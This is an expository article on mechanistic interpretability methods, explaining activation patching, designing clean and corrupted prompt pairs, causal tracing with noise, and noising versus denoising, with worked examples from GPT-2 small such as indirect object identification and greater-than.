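# Finding relevant nodes in transformers by hand: activation patching, ablation and designed prompts

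## Nodes, circuits and causal tests in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design from 2017, and one standard way to study them is to search by hand for the parts that produce a behaviour. A researcher picks a behaviour, writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, overwrites or removes some of the numbers the model computes as it processes them, and records how the output changes. After many rounds, the search may narrow to a small set of parts that seems to account for the behaviour. Researchers call the parts nodes and the set a circuit.

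Researchers study a model's internal computations because quite different computations can produce the same answer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or only on a superficial cue such as the mention of a demographic group. Both kinds of model would respond alike to many test prompts, but the first is much more likely to behave well on untested requests.

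### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. It is tiny by current standards, and several of the best-known hand searches used it. One example prompt, from the *Exploratory Analysis Demo* notebook for the TransformerLens software library, is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", which leaves the model to supply the next word. A tokenizer first splits the text into sixteen tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the notebook puts a start marker in front of them. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token and its position.

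From there on, every position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as its input, computes something, and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

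where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. Over twelve layers this unrolls into one long sum: the original token vectors, plus every attention output, plus every MLP output. A later layer can cancel something by adding its negative, but nothing in the design erases the stream and starts again. Most of what follows depends on that sum, because a researcher can swap out one term and leave the others alone.

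Only attention moves information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot products of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, while values determine what gets moved; Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. In the example, a head's query at the second "John" might match its key at the first "John", and the head could then add a signal to the second position that this name has already occurred. The twelve heads in a layer run in parallel and their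 outputs are added together, so it is natural to test a single head on its own.

The other half of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It maps the stream to a larger set of numbers called neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back. Roughly summarised, Barez and colleagues describe attention as routing and combining information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. This description is of the classic transformer. Newer models change some parts, such as the form of attention in Llama 3 and the kind of MLP block in DeepSeek-V3.

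After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. For the example prompt, " Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and " John" gets 15.35 and 4.54%. The logit gap of 2.74 makes " Mary" about fifteen times as probable as " John". Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of the final stream, so the gap can be split into contributions from each head and each MLP. This breakdown covers only a node's direct contribution to the output. A head in layer 3 might contribute nothing directly but still determine the answer through later heads that depend on it.

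### The model as a graph

To keep track of such dependence, researchers draw the model as a graph. Each head and each MLP is a node, and an edge runs from one node to any later node that takes its output as part of its input. Edges can skip layers, because whatever a node adds to the stream stays there for all later layers. In GPT-2 small, a head in the ninth layer takes input from 105 nodes: twelve heads and one MLP from each of the eight earlier layers, plus the token vectors. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately gives the model about 32,000 edges, the figure used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

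Yao and Prakash (2024) define a circuit in *Circuit Discovery* as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a task, defined by a dataset of prompts, from circuits for a single prompt. Researchers developed the patching methods mainly for tasks.

The researcher chooses which nodes the graph contains, and a search can only return those nodes. In the coarsest useful graph, each node is the whole residual stream after one layer at one position. The example prompt has 17 positions, counting the start marker, so 12 layers give 12 × 17 = 204 nodes to test. A result from this graph shows the layer and position where the information is found, but doesn't show which head or MLP put it there. If the nodes are heads and MLPs instead, there are 156 of them, or 2,652 if each position counts separately. Separating positions matters because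 a head may do one thing at the second "John" and another at the final "to", and a graph with one node per head combines the two into a single number.

Nodes can also be individual neurons. The main difficulty, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over an overlapping combination of neurons. Removing a polysemantic neuron therefore disturbs every concept it helps represent. Testing every group of neurons instead is impractical because $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups.

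Researchers can also use sparse features as nodes. To find them, they train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, the features, have one recognisable meaning more often than neurons do. However, the second network only approximates the activations it replaces, so a circuit made of features can leave out part of the model's real computation.

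Mueller and colleagues argue that the choice of unit depends on the goal of the study and that the field needs better units than it has now. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with coarse patches to the residual stream and moving to finer units only where patching has an effect.

### Why correlation is not enough

Before researchers intervened on activations, they mostly observed them. They usually used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations at some point in the network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the activations may contain the information by coincidence, with no effect on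 the model's predictions. The probe itself may also have learned the property from its training data, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the point with a toy network that adds three digits, $x + y + z$. Suppose someone guesses that the network first computes $x + y$ and stores it at a location $L_1$. A probe at $L_1$ might recover $x + y$, but it might equally recover $z$, because activations at $L_1$ can correlate with $z$ even if nothing downstream uses that correlation. The test is to run the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and replace the activation at $L_1$ with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If $L_1$ carries the partial sum and the network relies on it, the output has to become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the network does not use the information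 at $L_1$, however well a probe can decode it.

Nobody can check every pair of English sentences, as one could in principle with three digits, so the evidence always comes from a sample of prompts that somebody wrote. But researchers have a large advantage over those in most sciences, because they can run the same prompt through a language model twice, changing one activation and keeping everything else the same. Vig and colleagues compare this with a drug trial, where no one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

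Mueller and colleagues put the general quantity into a formula. For a prompt $x$, an output measure $m$ and a node $z$, the indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where $z_1$ is the value the node takes by itself and $z_2$ is the value the researcher forces on it. The "do" marks the difference between intervening and merely watching. The formula leaves open where $z_2$ should come from, and methods differ mostly on that.

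### Where the technique came from, and its many names

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Vig and colleagues explain it with an example from Judea Pearl. A drug for an illness causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the illness. The drug therefore acts on the illness both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In their adaptation, the prompt corresponds to the drug and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

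They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the GPT-2 model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. That change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man". This is activation patching, though they didn't call it that. In a companion experiment on pronouns in GPT-2 small, they intervened on ten attention heads and matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the match does not mean they were inactive.

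Also in April 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts described the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They used BERT, an earlier transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They swapped vectors between two inputs at each of 36 locations and checked whether the verdict changed as it should if that location held the relation between two key words (for instance, that all pugs are dogs). The operation is nearly the same as the one in Vig and colleagues' work, but the test is stricter. Vig and colleagues measured how far the output moved, while an interchange intervention tests whether the swap produces the answer predicted from an explicit algorithm.

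Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built on Vig and colleagues to study where a model stores facts. They ran the model on a prompt about the location of the Space Needle and saved its activations. Then they added random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer "Seattle". In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its saved value. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. This version, called causal tracing, has since become less popular. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the noise sometimes fails to corrupt anything, and that with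 slightly less noise the model can still recover the right answer.

Activation patching has no settled name. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as alternatives. They advise against "causal tracing" because some people use it for the noise method and others for any experiment that copies clean activations into a corrupted run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) treats activation patching as one variant of causal mediation analysis, while *Causal Abstraction* (2023) keeps the name "interchange intervention" and extends the method to variables that are spread over several parts of a network. Readers do best to ignore the label and check where the replacement values come from and which run receives them.

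### The three-step workflow

Most of this early work tested particular neurons, heads or features. Yao and Prakash date the change to 2022, when the first studies set out to find the whole circuit for a task in a language model. The best known of them concerned the "John and Mary" sentences above. Conmy and colleagues looked back over several such studies and found the same three steps in each:

1. Choose a behaviour, write a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and pick a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
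2. Choose the graph, meaning the grain of the nodes and whether to split them by token position.
3. Patch nodes and edges over and over, to strip away as many as possible that the behaviour does not need.

Their main illustration is a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model continues with a number greater than 17. The metric was the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. For comparison, the researchers wrote a second set of sentences that gave the model no reason to prefer particular endings. Patching pointed to MLPs in the late layers, and the researchers worked backwards from there to the attention heads and other early nodes that pick up the starting year. They tried to explain what each group of nodes was doing only after this search.

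Conmy and colleagues add that researchers repeat all three steps, with a slightly different dataset or level of detail, until they are satisfied with the explanation. A patching result may suggest that a head matters at only one position, so the researcher returns to step two. The prompts may also turn out to measure something unintended. In an example from a TransformerLens notebook, the last normalisation step in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. If "John" were the wrong answer in every prompt, this effect would be mixed up with the behaviour under study. The notebook therefore uses every sentence twice, with each name as the right answer once.

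The workflow doesn't specify when to stop, and early choices can determine what the later step finds. Conmy and colleagues saw this when they automated step three with an algorithm called ACDC and ran it on two tiny transformers whose algorithms, and therefore correct circuits, they already knew. ACDC did badly on both when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Researchers don't know the correct circuit in a real language model, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, the loop just described, from confirmatory patching, in which the researcher commits to a proposed circuit and tests it by patching many nodes at once.

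## Writing the prompts and their corrupted counterparts

To study a behaviour by patching, a researcher first needs two sets of prompts. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompts. Each clean prompt has a corrupted partner, in which the information the behaviour depends on is missing or different. Patching copies activations between the model's runs on the two prompts, so the corrupted prompt affects the result as much as the clean one does.

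### From a behaviour to a template

Researchers usually write a few sentence templates and fill the gaps at random. For the "John and Mary" sentences, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". The right answer is [A], the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. They also used the templates with the first two names swapped, so a model that always picked the second name would often be wrong.

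Every name, place and object in these prompts is a single token, so the researcher can read the answer as one logit at the last position. Single tokens also keep the prompts the same length. This matters because patching copies the activation at a given position in one run, say the tenth, into the same position in the other. If one prompt had an extra token near the start, the activation for "gave" might replace the one for "a". In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), the corrupted prompts keep the format and length of the originals so that the researchers can attribute any change in the output to the altered facts or rules.

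The tokenizer can also rule out some examples. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used the template "The [noun] lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 nouns such as "war" and "pilgrimage" and many start years. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but has a single token for 1700. In ordinary text, "17" is therefore never followed by "00", so the model isn't trained to predict that ending. Hanna and colleagues left out all single-token years. They also left out the first and last remaining start years of each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending.

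Next, the researcher checks that the model can do the task. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. On 10,000 greater-than prompts, the total probability of the valid endings was 81.7 percentage points higher than that of the invalid ones. A model that always answered "99" would also do well on that measure, so Hanna and colleagues checked separately that probability rises sharply just after the start year.

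If a model is less reliable, researchers can drop the prompts it gets wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, kept a clean prompt only if the model predicted the right closing token, and its corrupted counterpart only if the model scored the other answer higher. This filtering makes the patching results easier to interpret, but a circuit found this way describes only the cases where the model succeeds.

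### Patching finds only what differs

The table shows one prompt pair for each of four commonly studied tasks. In docstring completion, a small model continues the notes describing a Python function's arguments and must name the next argument. The docstring example comes from Conmy and colleagues, and the method of corrupting it comes from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

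| Task | Clean prompt and answer | Corrupted prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of → Paris | Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of → Kyoto |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 → 33 or later | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 → 02 or later |
| Docstring | `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option)` … `:param state` … `:param size` … `:param` → `shape` | The same, with a random word in place of `shape` in the first line |
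| IOI | John and Mary … John gave a bottle of milk to → Mary | John and Mary … Mary gave a bottle of milk to → John |

In the first and last rows, the corrupted prompt has its own right answer, which competes with the original one. In the greater-than pair, by contrast, almost any ending is valid after 1701, so a node that normally boosts endings above 32 now boosts endings above 01, including many that are wrong for the clean prompt.

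A patching experiment can only find nodes whose activations differ between the two prompts, because a node with the same value on both has an indirect effect of exactly zero, however much the model's output depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the nodes that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss nodes that encode that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because those nodes have the same activations in both runs.

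The same clean prompt can therefore be used in several searches, each with a different corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark. To find where it represents the language of the prompt, they suggest an Italian version of the sentence. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" targets the nodes that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, likewise uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one with a different answer symbol and one with different answer content, and remarks that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

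It is easy to hold something constant by accident. Conmy and colleagues did this with two tiny transformers whose circuits they already knew. Some nodes in those circuits depended only on token positions, which are the same in any two prompts of equal length, so patching with ordinary corrupted prompts recovered none of these nodes. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted runs as well to find them.

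### Six ways to corrupt one sentence

The IOI sentence shows how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters. Its clean form is "John and Mary … John gave a bottle of milk to", and the correct answer is "Mary". Most of the corruptions below come from Heimersheim and Nanda; the fourth follows a design by Wang and colleagues.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
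| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | The names, but not their pattern |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Both the name and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The name of the indirect object, which still comes second |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | The position of the indirect object, but not its name |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | No name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and no name occurs twice |

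Suppose one head's output encodes "the answer is Mary" and another's encodes "the answer is the second name". Patching the first head would have an effect with any of the first three corruptions, but not with the fourth, where the answer is still Mary. Patching the second head would have an effect only with the second and fourth. Comparing results across several corruptions can therefore distinguish two heads that a single corruption might not.

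Wang and colleagues used this approach to test whether four heads in GPT-2 small, whose output steers later heads away from the repeated name, pass on the name itself or its position. They built six datasets by combining two positions for the repeated name (the original or the opposite one) with three choices of name (the original, a random one or the other name in the sentence). Then they patched the outputs of all four heads from each dataset into the original prompts and measured the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name.

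| Repeated name | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. Changing the position alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, while changing only the name does not. The six numbers are close to $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Wang and colleagues also patched from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of the name. The logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57, so the heads seem to pass on a relative position rather than one counted from the start of the prompt.

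### Narrow contrasts for exploring, wide ones for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with narrow contrasts, meaning pairs of prompts that differ only slightly. If only the position of a name differs, any node with an effect must carry something that depends on that position. An effect could have several explanations if all the names differ and the repetition is gone too. Narrow contrasts also reduce the errors that come with each direction of patching. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tends to reveal too few nodes, because restoring one node often doesn't bring back the answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tends to flag too many, because damage to almost any part can spoil the answer.

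To confirm a circuit, the researcher needs corrupted prompts that differ from the clean ones in everything the circuit is supposed to compute. The researcher corrupts every node outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the model still does the task. Suppose the corrupted prompts were "Alice and Bob … Alice", with the repeated name in the same place as in the clean prompt. Nodes outside the circuit would still carry the correct information that the first name occurs twice, so an incomplete circuit could pass the test.

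Wang and colleagues faced the same issue when they removed nodes by replacing their activations with an average. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over such prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice. They instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names (the last row of the table of corruptions). They kept the same templates so that the average would preserve the grammar of each sentence, and therefore even this wide contrast can't show how GPT-2 small recognises the kind of sentence it is reading.

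### Causal tracing with random noise

Some researchers corrupt the original prompt instead of writing a second one. In the causal tracing described in the previous section, Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the subject's token vectors. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, and they repeated each run with ten noise samples. The method needs no partner sentence of the same length, so it is easy to apply to many facts.

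Meng and colleagues chose facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Restoring a clean state worked well in two regions. One was the last few layers at the last token, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the end of the prompt. They present this second region, which includes the layer-15 state mentioned earlier, as a new discovery.

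To see whether MLPs or attention were responsible for this earlier region, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of one and left those of the other corrupted. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they restored an early state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the early state then lost its effect, which did not happen when they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

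The average hides some exceptions. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the important token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) later reported a similar pattern for 501 facts in the larger model GPT-J, with a stronger role for attention in the earliest layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports it in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But both studies also used Gaussian noise, so they can't show whether the pattern depends on the noise.

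### The same facts with token swaps

Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of prompts drawn from those Meng and colleagues had used. The two prompts in a pair have the same length but different answers, as in the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple pair. They call swapping key tokens for similar ones symmetric token replacement. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They ran GPT-2 XL with both kinds of corruption and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time.

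Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was much weaker with token swaps, where it was between a half and a fifth as high, depending on how many layers were restored together. Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak to some extent. In one set of runs with noise, the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

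Part of the gap may arise because the two methods corrupt different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple still leaves a famous building in the prompt. Strong noise can also remove the information that the subject is a famous building, which leaves more for the MLPs to restore. If so, the peak under noise is real but includes more than the retrieval of one particular fact.

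In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with GPT-J, token swaps gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did on addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. Noise therefore does not always inflate results, and no simple correction would convert a result from one method into a result from the other.

### What noise does to attention heads

Zhang and Nanda's more serious concern is that noise gives the model vectors it never received in training, whereas a swapped token gives it another ordinary sentence. The noisy vectors may put later nodes into off-distribution states, meaning internal states that ordinary inputs would not produce, and patching would then measure how a malfunctioning model recovers.

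Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in the three Name Mover Heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. These heads copy a name into the output. On 500 clean IOI prompts, the heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept the usual pattern, and the heads attended to the other name. Adding noise to the second "John" instead reduced attention to the right name to 0.26, with 0.21 on the first "John".

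By itself, this split is weak evidence of a malfunction. The model uses the second "John" to determine which name to avoid, so a model working normally might also split between the two names without it. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the four earlier heads that steer the Name Movers, which should give the Name Movers the information they need. With token swaps, this fully restored the logit difference (1.04, where 1 is the clean level). With noise, it restored only 0.49, and the Name Movers did not return to their normal attention pattern, so something else in the noisy run was still disrupting them.

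Zhang and Nanda also found a head in the first layer that seemed to harm performance when they used noise, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. This head reads the noisy vectors almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. In the greater-than task, noise and token swaps picked out mostly different heads, and only those found with swaps fitted well with the circuit Hanna and colleagues had described. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for off-distribution behaviour tentative. They recommend token swaps whenever possible, and noise only where no similar token exists or the lengths can't be matched.

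### Which token to corrupt

Even with token swaps, the researcher has to choose which token to change. Zhang and Nanda show how much this choice affects the results in the IOI task. They patched each head in GPT-2 small separately and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

In the first version, they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, the "John" who gives the milk. They tried swaps and noise, and measured the effect of each in three ways. Every combination missed 9.6 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), two of the three Name Mover Heads. Most combinations found three of the four heads that steer the Name Mover Heads.

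In the second version, they left that token unchanged and corrupted the first mention of the subject and the indirect object, "John and Mary". Five of the six combinations found all three Name Mover Heads, but none found any of the steering heads.

The roles of the heads may explain this. In "John and Mary … Mary", both names are still available to copy, and only the information about which one to copy is wrong. Restoring a steering head redirects several Name Movers at once, while restoring one Name Mover corrects only its own output. In "Alice and Bob … John", "Mary" is not in the prompt, so a restored steering head can at best direct attention to the second name, "Bob". A restored Name Mover has a large effect because it brings in "Mary" from the clean run.

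A researcher who had tried only one of these corruptions could have found half of the circuit with no sign that the rest was missing. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend corrupting different tokens in turn. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that using rarer or more common words in the prompts can also change which edges a search returns, even when the resulting circuits do the same job.

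Comparing search methods requires using the same pairs of original and corrupted prompts, because different pairs could by themselves make the methods disagree. The MIB benchmark, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes, therefore assigns a fixed corrupted partner to every prompt. A high score means that a circuit accounts for the difference between the prompts in those pairs, and the same circuit might do worse with other partners.

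## Activation patching step by step

Given a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it, a researcher measures the effect of one node in three runs of the model. Suppose the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, and the node is an attention head.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt. The researcher stores the activations of every node of interest and notes the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
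2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher notes the same logit difference.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again. When it reaches the chosen head, the software replaces the head's output with the one from the clean run, and the model computes everything after that as usual.

Everything computed before the patched head stays as it was in the corrupted run, and so do the other heads in the same layer, because they don't read its output. Later layers recompute their outputs from a residual stream that contains one clean term among many corrupted ones. If the researcher patches the head at only one position, earlier positions can't change, because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it.

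*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, includes a useful check on the patching code. Running the code without overwriting any activations has to give exactly the same probability as the unpatched run.

### The normalised effect

Researchers usually express the result as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

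where $m$ is the chosen metric, here the logit difference. Say it is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The patch has moved the output by 4.5 out of a possible 6.0, so the effect is 0.75. This doesn't mean that the head does three quarters of the work, since the effects of different nodes can add up to more or less than 1.

The effect can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patched logit difference of 3.6 would give 1.1, and one of −4.0 would give about −0.17. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats such values as a sign that the node interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation, and adds that the formula is only useful when the denominator is positive and not too small.

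With symmetric prompts like these, a value near 0.5 can be misleading. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the extreme case of a patch that sets every logit to zero. The logit difference is then 0, so the formula gives (0 + 3)/6 = 0.5, even though the patch has removed the model's preference for "John" without restoring its preference for "Mary".

### Reading a heatmap

Each patched run tests one node, so a search repeats the run for every node in the graph, using the same stored activations. The results usually go into a heatmap, where the colour of each cell shows the effect of one patch.

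Using the pair of prompts above, Nanda patched the whole residual stream of GPT-2 small at the start of each layer, one position at a time. Patching tokens before the second "John" has no effect, because the two prompts are identical up to there. In the early layers, only patching the second "John" has a strong effect. Around layers 7 and 8, this effect fades and patching the last token begins to have a strong effect, which continues through the final layer.

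The top and bottom of this heatmap are no surprise, because the prompts differ only at the second "John" and the model produces its answer at the last token. The middle shows that the signal moves from the second "John" to the last token over about two layers, without stopping at the words in between.

The heatmap doesn't show what the model does with the signal. Earlier heads may detect that "John" is a repeated name and send that fact to the last token, or heads in layers 7 and 8 may copy the name "John" to the last token, where later heads would rule it out as an answer. Nanda points out that the heatmap is consistent with both mechanisms.

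A second sweep can patch individual heads, which gives a grid of 12 layers by 12 heads. Strong cells in layers 7 and 8 would be candidates for the heads that move the signal. A negative cell means that restoring the head's clean output pushed the model further from the clean answer, so the head normally works against that answer. Patching each head separately at each position makes the grid much larger. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens would need 120,000 patched runs. Researchers often use gradients to estimate the results for such large grids.

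### Noising and denoising

The procedure so far is denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. In noising, the researcher instead stores activations from the corrupted prompt and inserts one into a run on the clean prompt. The same formula works, but a score of 1 now means that the patch left the behaviour intact, and 0 means that it removed the behaviour completely.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results for the same node because the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt in denoising and on the clean prompt in noising.

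Suppose, for example, that nodes A and B feed into node C, and only C affects the output. Let 1 stand for a node's value on the clean prompt and 0 for its value on the corrupted prompt. The table shows what happens to C when the researcher patches A alone.

| How C combines its inputs | Noising A (B stays at 1) | Denoising A (B stays at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | C goes from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
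| A OR B | C stays at 1 | C goes from 0 to 1 |
| A + B | C goes from 2 to 1 | C goes from 0 to 1 |

If C is an AND gate, it needs both inputs. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C is an OR gate, one clean input is enough. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect because the other still supplies the signal. Noising and denoising C itself both have an effect.

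According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND-like structures can arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structures can arise when several heads do the same job. These heads can include backup heads, which take over when another head fails (self-repair). The third row comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which calls it an ADDER gate.

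A null result is therefore hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, gives the rule that if a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. The AND row is a counterexample, since A carries half of what C needs, yet patching A alone has no effect. Similarly, in the OR row, noising A or B alone has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* argues that most circuit-finding methods rely on noising and so can't fully recover OR gates. Noising A and B together would reveal the OR gate, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads, and a gate may have more than two inputs.

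Running both noising and denoising on each node takes less compute. A node that has an effect only under noising is probably part of an AND gate, and one that has an effect only under denoising is probably part of an OR gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) separates the three kinds of gate by building one circuit with noising and another with denoising.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when patching a node changes the behaviour, this shows neither that the node is necessary nor that it is the only one that would work. Researchers nevertheless often conclude that the node is the mechanism. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards supporting that conclusion.

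### How far the two directions disagree

Real nodes are rarely pure AND or OR gates, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for the difference. Write $m(p, q)$ for the metric when the model runs on prompt $p$ and the node has its activation from prompt $q$, with $c$ for clean and $k$ for corrupted. The two effects, before normalising, are

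$$N = m(c,c) - m(c,k) \quad\text{(noising)}, \qquad D = m(k,c) - m(k,k) \quad\text{(denoising)}.$$

The difference $N - D$ is called the interaction. It measures how much the node's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the table above, it is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for addition.

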